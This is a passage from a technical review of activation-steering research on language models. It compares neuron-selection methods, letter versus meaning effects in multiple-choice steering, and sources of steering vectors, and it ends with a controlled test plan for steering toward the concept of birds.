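Random directions are an easy control to beat because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the concept direction. Shuffling the labels by swapping the texts in some pairs gives a much harder control, but a quarter of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the concept direction. The four that beat the concept direction all had a similarity above 0.8, so they were nearly copies of it. Researchers who use shuffled labels should therefore also report how similar the shuffled directions are to the real one.

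### Model size and steerability

Wu and colleagues first steered the Qwen3 models without these requirements, using raw directions, a fixed layer and the probability of the first target token. The effect rose steadily with model size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so steerability seemed to emerge with scale.

They then normalised the strength, chose the layer and strength on three-quarters of the concepts, and scored the remaining quarter. The effect was now positive in every model but showed no significant trend with model size. In order of size, the five models scored 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The effect was also significantly positive in all five models with 24 billion parameters or more.

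The data don't rule out a moderate rise. Wu and colleagues estimate that excluding a slope of about 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. Their interval may also be too narrow. When they repeated the analysis with three prompts per concept instead of six, the interval ran from −2.87 to 4.05. Halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by at most about 40 percent, but this one became eight times as wide.

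Even with raw units and a fixed layer, the trend was no longer significant when the outcome measure compared words for the target concept with words for its partner. The apparent rise therefore depended on the combination of units, layer and outcome measure.

Steering can have a large effect on these word probabilities even when the model can't write about the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the Paris direction with c = 0.2 moved an ordinary story to a "charming Parisian street". With c = 0.35, the model only repeated "Parisian". The search for the best strength started at 0.25 and compared strengths only by the word probabilities, so it could select strengths at which the model no longer writes sentences.

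### Selective neurons on new text

As described earlier, the d′ of the most selective neurons (the gap between their average activations on concept and neutral texts, in standard deviations) fell from about 6 to about 2 on new texts. Luck can account for a fall of this size. With five sentences about Paris and ten neutral ones, the best of 400,000 unrelated neurons would reach a d′ of about 4 by chance if activations follow a bell curve.

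A typical selected neuron was still a good detector of the concept, since a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92. But clamping one such neuron didn't introduce the concept, while using the direction built from the whole layer did.

This comparison favors the whole-layer direction. A single neuron whose output weights have a length of 1 would need an activation 40 above normal to match the push of 40 in the earlier example. That is probably far outside its usual range, and at a lower activation it might be too weak. Wu and colleagues give no figures for the clamp. They also didn't try sets of 30 or more neurons, as most of the methods described so far do, so their result is good evidence against steering with one excellent detector but not much evidence about steering with many.

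### Number neurons and language neurons

In two other experiments, the conclusion depended on how the neurons were selected. Wu and colleagues gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40. When they ranked neurons by correlation with n, the activations of all the top neurons rose or fell steadily as n increased. When they ranked neurons by how well a curve that could have a peak fitted their activations, they found neurons with bell-shaped responses in every model. The share of these neurons in the top 30 ranged from zero in several Qwen models to 43 percent in one Llama model.

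The correlation misses neurons tuned to a particular number, because a neuron that peaks at 20 and falls off equally on both sides has a correlation of almost zero with n, even if it responds perfectly to numbers near 20. AP and AUROC similarly miss neurons that the concept suppresses.

Some of the bell-shaped neurons may just detect particular digits. To check, Wu and colleagues compared each neuron's responses to numbers written as digits ("17") and as words ("seventeen"). In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two sets of responses correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for random neurons, so many of the bell-shaped neurons seem to respond partly to quantity. These comparisons do not test whether the neurons make a model write a number.

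In the language experiment, Wu and colleagues zeroed neurons for Chinese or English and measured how much worse the model predicted each language. When they ranked the neurons by activation times gradient, zeroing the Chinese neurons harmed prediction of Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English neurons harmed prediction of English significantly more in only five.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on nine models, ranking neurons by the difference in activation between the languages. This time the Chinese neurons had a significant selective effect in seven models, and so did the English neurons. By this count the asymmetry disappeared, although Wu and colleagues say it flipped. The test used only 12 sentences per language.

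They see this as a case where detecting a language differs from being important for it. But in most models, the neurons they picked by activation did affect the language those neurons detected. For English, the activation ranking succeeded in a larger share of models than the gradient ranking did, though the two rankings were tested on different sets of models. So the result doesn't show that gradients are better than activations for finding neurons to zero.

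The experiment that involved no selection or intervention gave the most consistent result. In all 17 models, a linear probe estimated the latitude and longitude of cities it had not seen in training, explaining roughly half of the variation.

### A push towards the answer or towards its letter

A vector can pass a test of specificity and still steer towards the wrong thing. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about social norms. The model had to classify a behavior as taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

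The researchers computed mean-difference vectors from the residual stream just before the answer, comparing situations with different correct answers. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer. If A now stands for "expected", a vector that promotes that meaning should favor A, whereas a vector that promotes the letter C should still favor C.

The table gives the average shift in log-probability towards the target's original letter and towards its meaning, across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length.

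| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The other rows suggest that the vectors mostly control letters, even though they look like excellent controls for judgments about norms in the original format. Gao and colleagues identified the few directions in the residual stream to which the letters' logits were most sensitive. The part of the vector along those directions accounted for 15.4 percent of its squared length but produced 96.3 percent of the shift towards the letters.

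This isn't true of every model or task. When Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and used X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 as labels, the vectors in Qwen2.5 7B followed the meaning more than the label. On another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, the average effect across models followed the meaning however the letters were assigned. They used earlier layers for that dataset, which may explain some of the difference, since the preference for letters on the first dataset appeared mainly in later layers.

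Averaging the vectors from all six letter assignments made the shift towards the meaning larger than the shift towards the letter in Llama and Gemma, and nearly as large in Mistral.

These experiments steered with whole vectors, so they don't show whether selected neurons have the same problem. In a related test that comes closer to selection, Gao and colleagues picked attention heads by how accurately a probe on each head predicted the answer, then steered only those heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe on the best head was 78.5 percent accurate, but steering the selected heads didn't help even with the original letters. Steering did help in the other three models, but the shift again followed the letters more than the meanings.

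Multiple-choice results can also differ from what a model writes. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for refusal and sycophancy in two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice answers toward refusal, but on open questions it changed refusal by only −0.13 on a 0-to-10 scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. The sycophancy vector didn't raise sycophancy in multiple choice but raised it by 1.11 points in open answers.

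### Reading the model before it writes

A concept set usually consists of finished texts that already contain the concept. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that such texts can be a poor source of steering vectors. They steered three models towards 20 targets, including everyday things such as cats and coffee, styles such as heavy use of emoji, and refusal. They counted an answer as a success only if it expressed the target and remained readable.

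They built vectors from three kinds of text and read the residual stream at the last token or averaged it over all tokens. The table gives the average success rate in percent, with the best layers and strength for each combination.

| Source text | Last token | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6 | 33.3 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Answer only | 21.6 | 19.8 |

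The best source contains only an instruction to produce the target behavior, not the behavior itself. Ye and colleagues argue that a steering signal is strongest just before a model produces the behavior. The instruction could be another reason, since the worst source lacks it. But the first two rows both include the instruction, and adding a finished answer halves the success rate at the last token.

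Choosing the best settings on the test questions inflates all these rates, so Ye and colleagues repeated the main comparison with settings chosen on separate questions. Reading the last token of the instruction and question still beat averaging over answers, by 20 to 29 percentage points depending on the model. A second judge model gave much higher scores overall but also ranked averaging over answers last.

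They improved the vectors further by subtracting the model's activations on a closely matched text. To steer towards dogs, they gave the model an instruction and examples about dogs, then a question and an unfinished answer ending in "I feel less stressed with my". They read the residual stream at "my" and subtracted its value at the same word when the instruction and examples were left out. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with the average of these differences had a success rate of 86 percent, compared with 60 percent when they subtracted activations on ordinary negative examples and 29 percent when they subtracted nothing.

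Ye and colleagues also steered with whole vectors and didn't test selected neurons. In their most similar test, they took SAE features that were consistently active on the source texts and kept whichever one steered best. In Gemma, steering succeeded 70 percent of the time with features found at the last token of the instruction and question, and 21 percent with features found by averaging over answers. Ranking neurons by their activation at "my" instead of on finished texts about dogs might similarly favor neurons that help to produce the concept. Drechsel and Herbold's experiments with SAE features selected before or after a pronoun also suggest this.

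### A test plan for one concept

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the 30 feed-forward neurons that best detect birds also make a model write about birds. The following plan would give a fairly clear answer.

1. Collect 600 texts about birds and 600 about other animals, matched in length and source. Use 400 of each to rank the neurons. Keep the rest, which should cover different species and come from a different source, to check how selective the chosen neurons are.
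2. Take the top 30 neurons by AP and, separately, the top 30 by gradient times difference, with the probability of bird words as the target.
3. Write 300 neutral openings, such as "Last weekend we", and use 100 of them for tuning. Steer with each set at strengths of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent of the residual stream's length. Choose the strength that gives the most readable texts about birds.
4. Freeze the neurons and the strength, then generate from the other 200 openings. Have a judge score topic and fluency separately, and count a text as a success only if it passes both. Measure perplexity with another model as a check on the judge.
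5. Run the same test with the controls described below.
6. Repeat everything in a model from another family, including the ranking, since neurons in different models don't correspond to one another.
7. Return to the first model and use its frozen neurons on a second task, such as answering everyday questions in English and Spanish.

The strength sweep matters because the right level is hard to predict. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning, in which too little strength changes nothing and too much degrades the output. The researcher should report success and fluency at every strength tested. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Any activation-steering method that expressed concepts more strongly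 than a written prompt also caused more side effects overall.

The comparison included two methods that choose units by their response to inputs, AUSteer and SAE-A. In the 2-billion-parameter model, each raised the AxBench-style score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2. This is weak evidence against AUSteer's choice of units, because its designers built it mainly to improve accuracy on benchmarks.

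Testing on a second task can reveal damage that doesn't show up on the first. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to four other languages in that model, the mean-difference vector still raised the concept rating by 0.31 points, but the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58 points on a two-point scale.

The plan needs several controls, each for a different alternative explanation:

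- 99 random sets of 30 neurons, with the same number in each layer as the AP set and a steering vector of the same length. If the AP set beats all 99, the probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 100.
- 30 neurons with highly variable activations but low AP. *NeuroActiSep* includes a control of this kind because the lowest-ranked neurons may simply be almost inactive.
- 30 neurons for a null concept, found by splitting the texts about other animals into two random groups and ranking as before.
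- 30 neurons for fish, which should produce more fish than birds.
- The bird neurons with the sign of their steering vector reversed, which should make birds less likely on openings that invite them, such as "In the tree we saw".
- A direction built from the whole layer, and a written request to mention birds.

With 200 openings and success rates of 40 percent for steering and 20 percent for a control, the difference has a margin of error of about 9 points. This sample is large enough to detect a strong effect but not a gain of 5 points. The random sets require 19,800 short texts, far fewer than one run of the main toxicity benchmark.

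| Result on the test openings | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The AP neurons beat the controls and do as well as the gradient neurons | Good detectors of birds also produce text about birds |
| The AP neurons do no better than random ones, but the gradient neurons steer | Some neurons can produce the concept, but AP misses them |
| Neither set steers, but the whole-layer direction does | Steering needs more neurons than 30, or units other than feed-forward neurons |
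| Only the written request works | The model can write about birds, but none of these interventions makes it do so |

If steering with the fish neurons produces as much text about birds as steering with the bird neurons does, the ranking has probably found neurons for animals in general. The researcher would then need harder negative texts before testing again.
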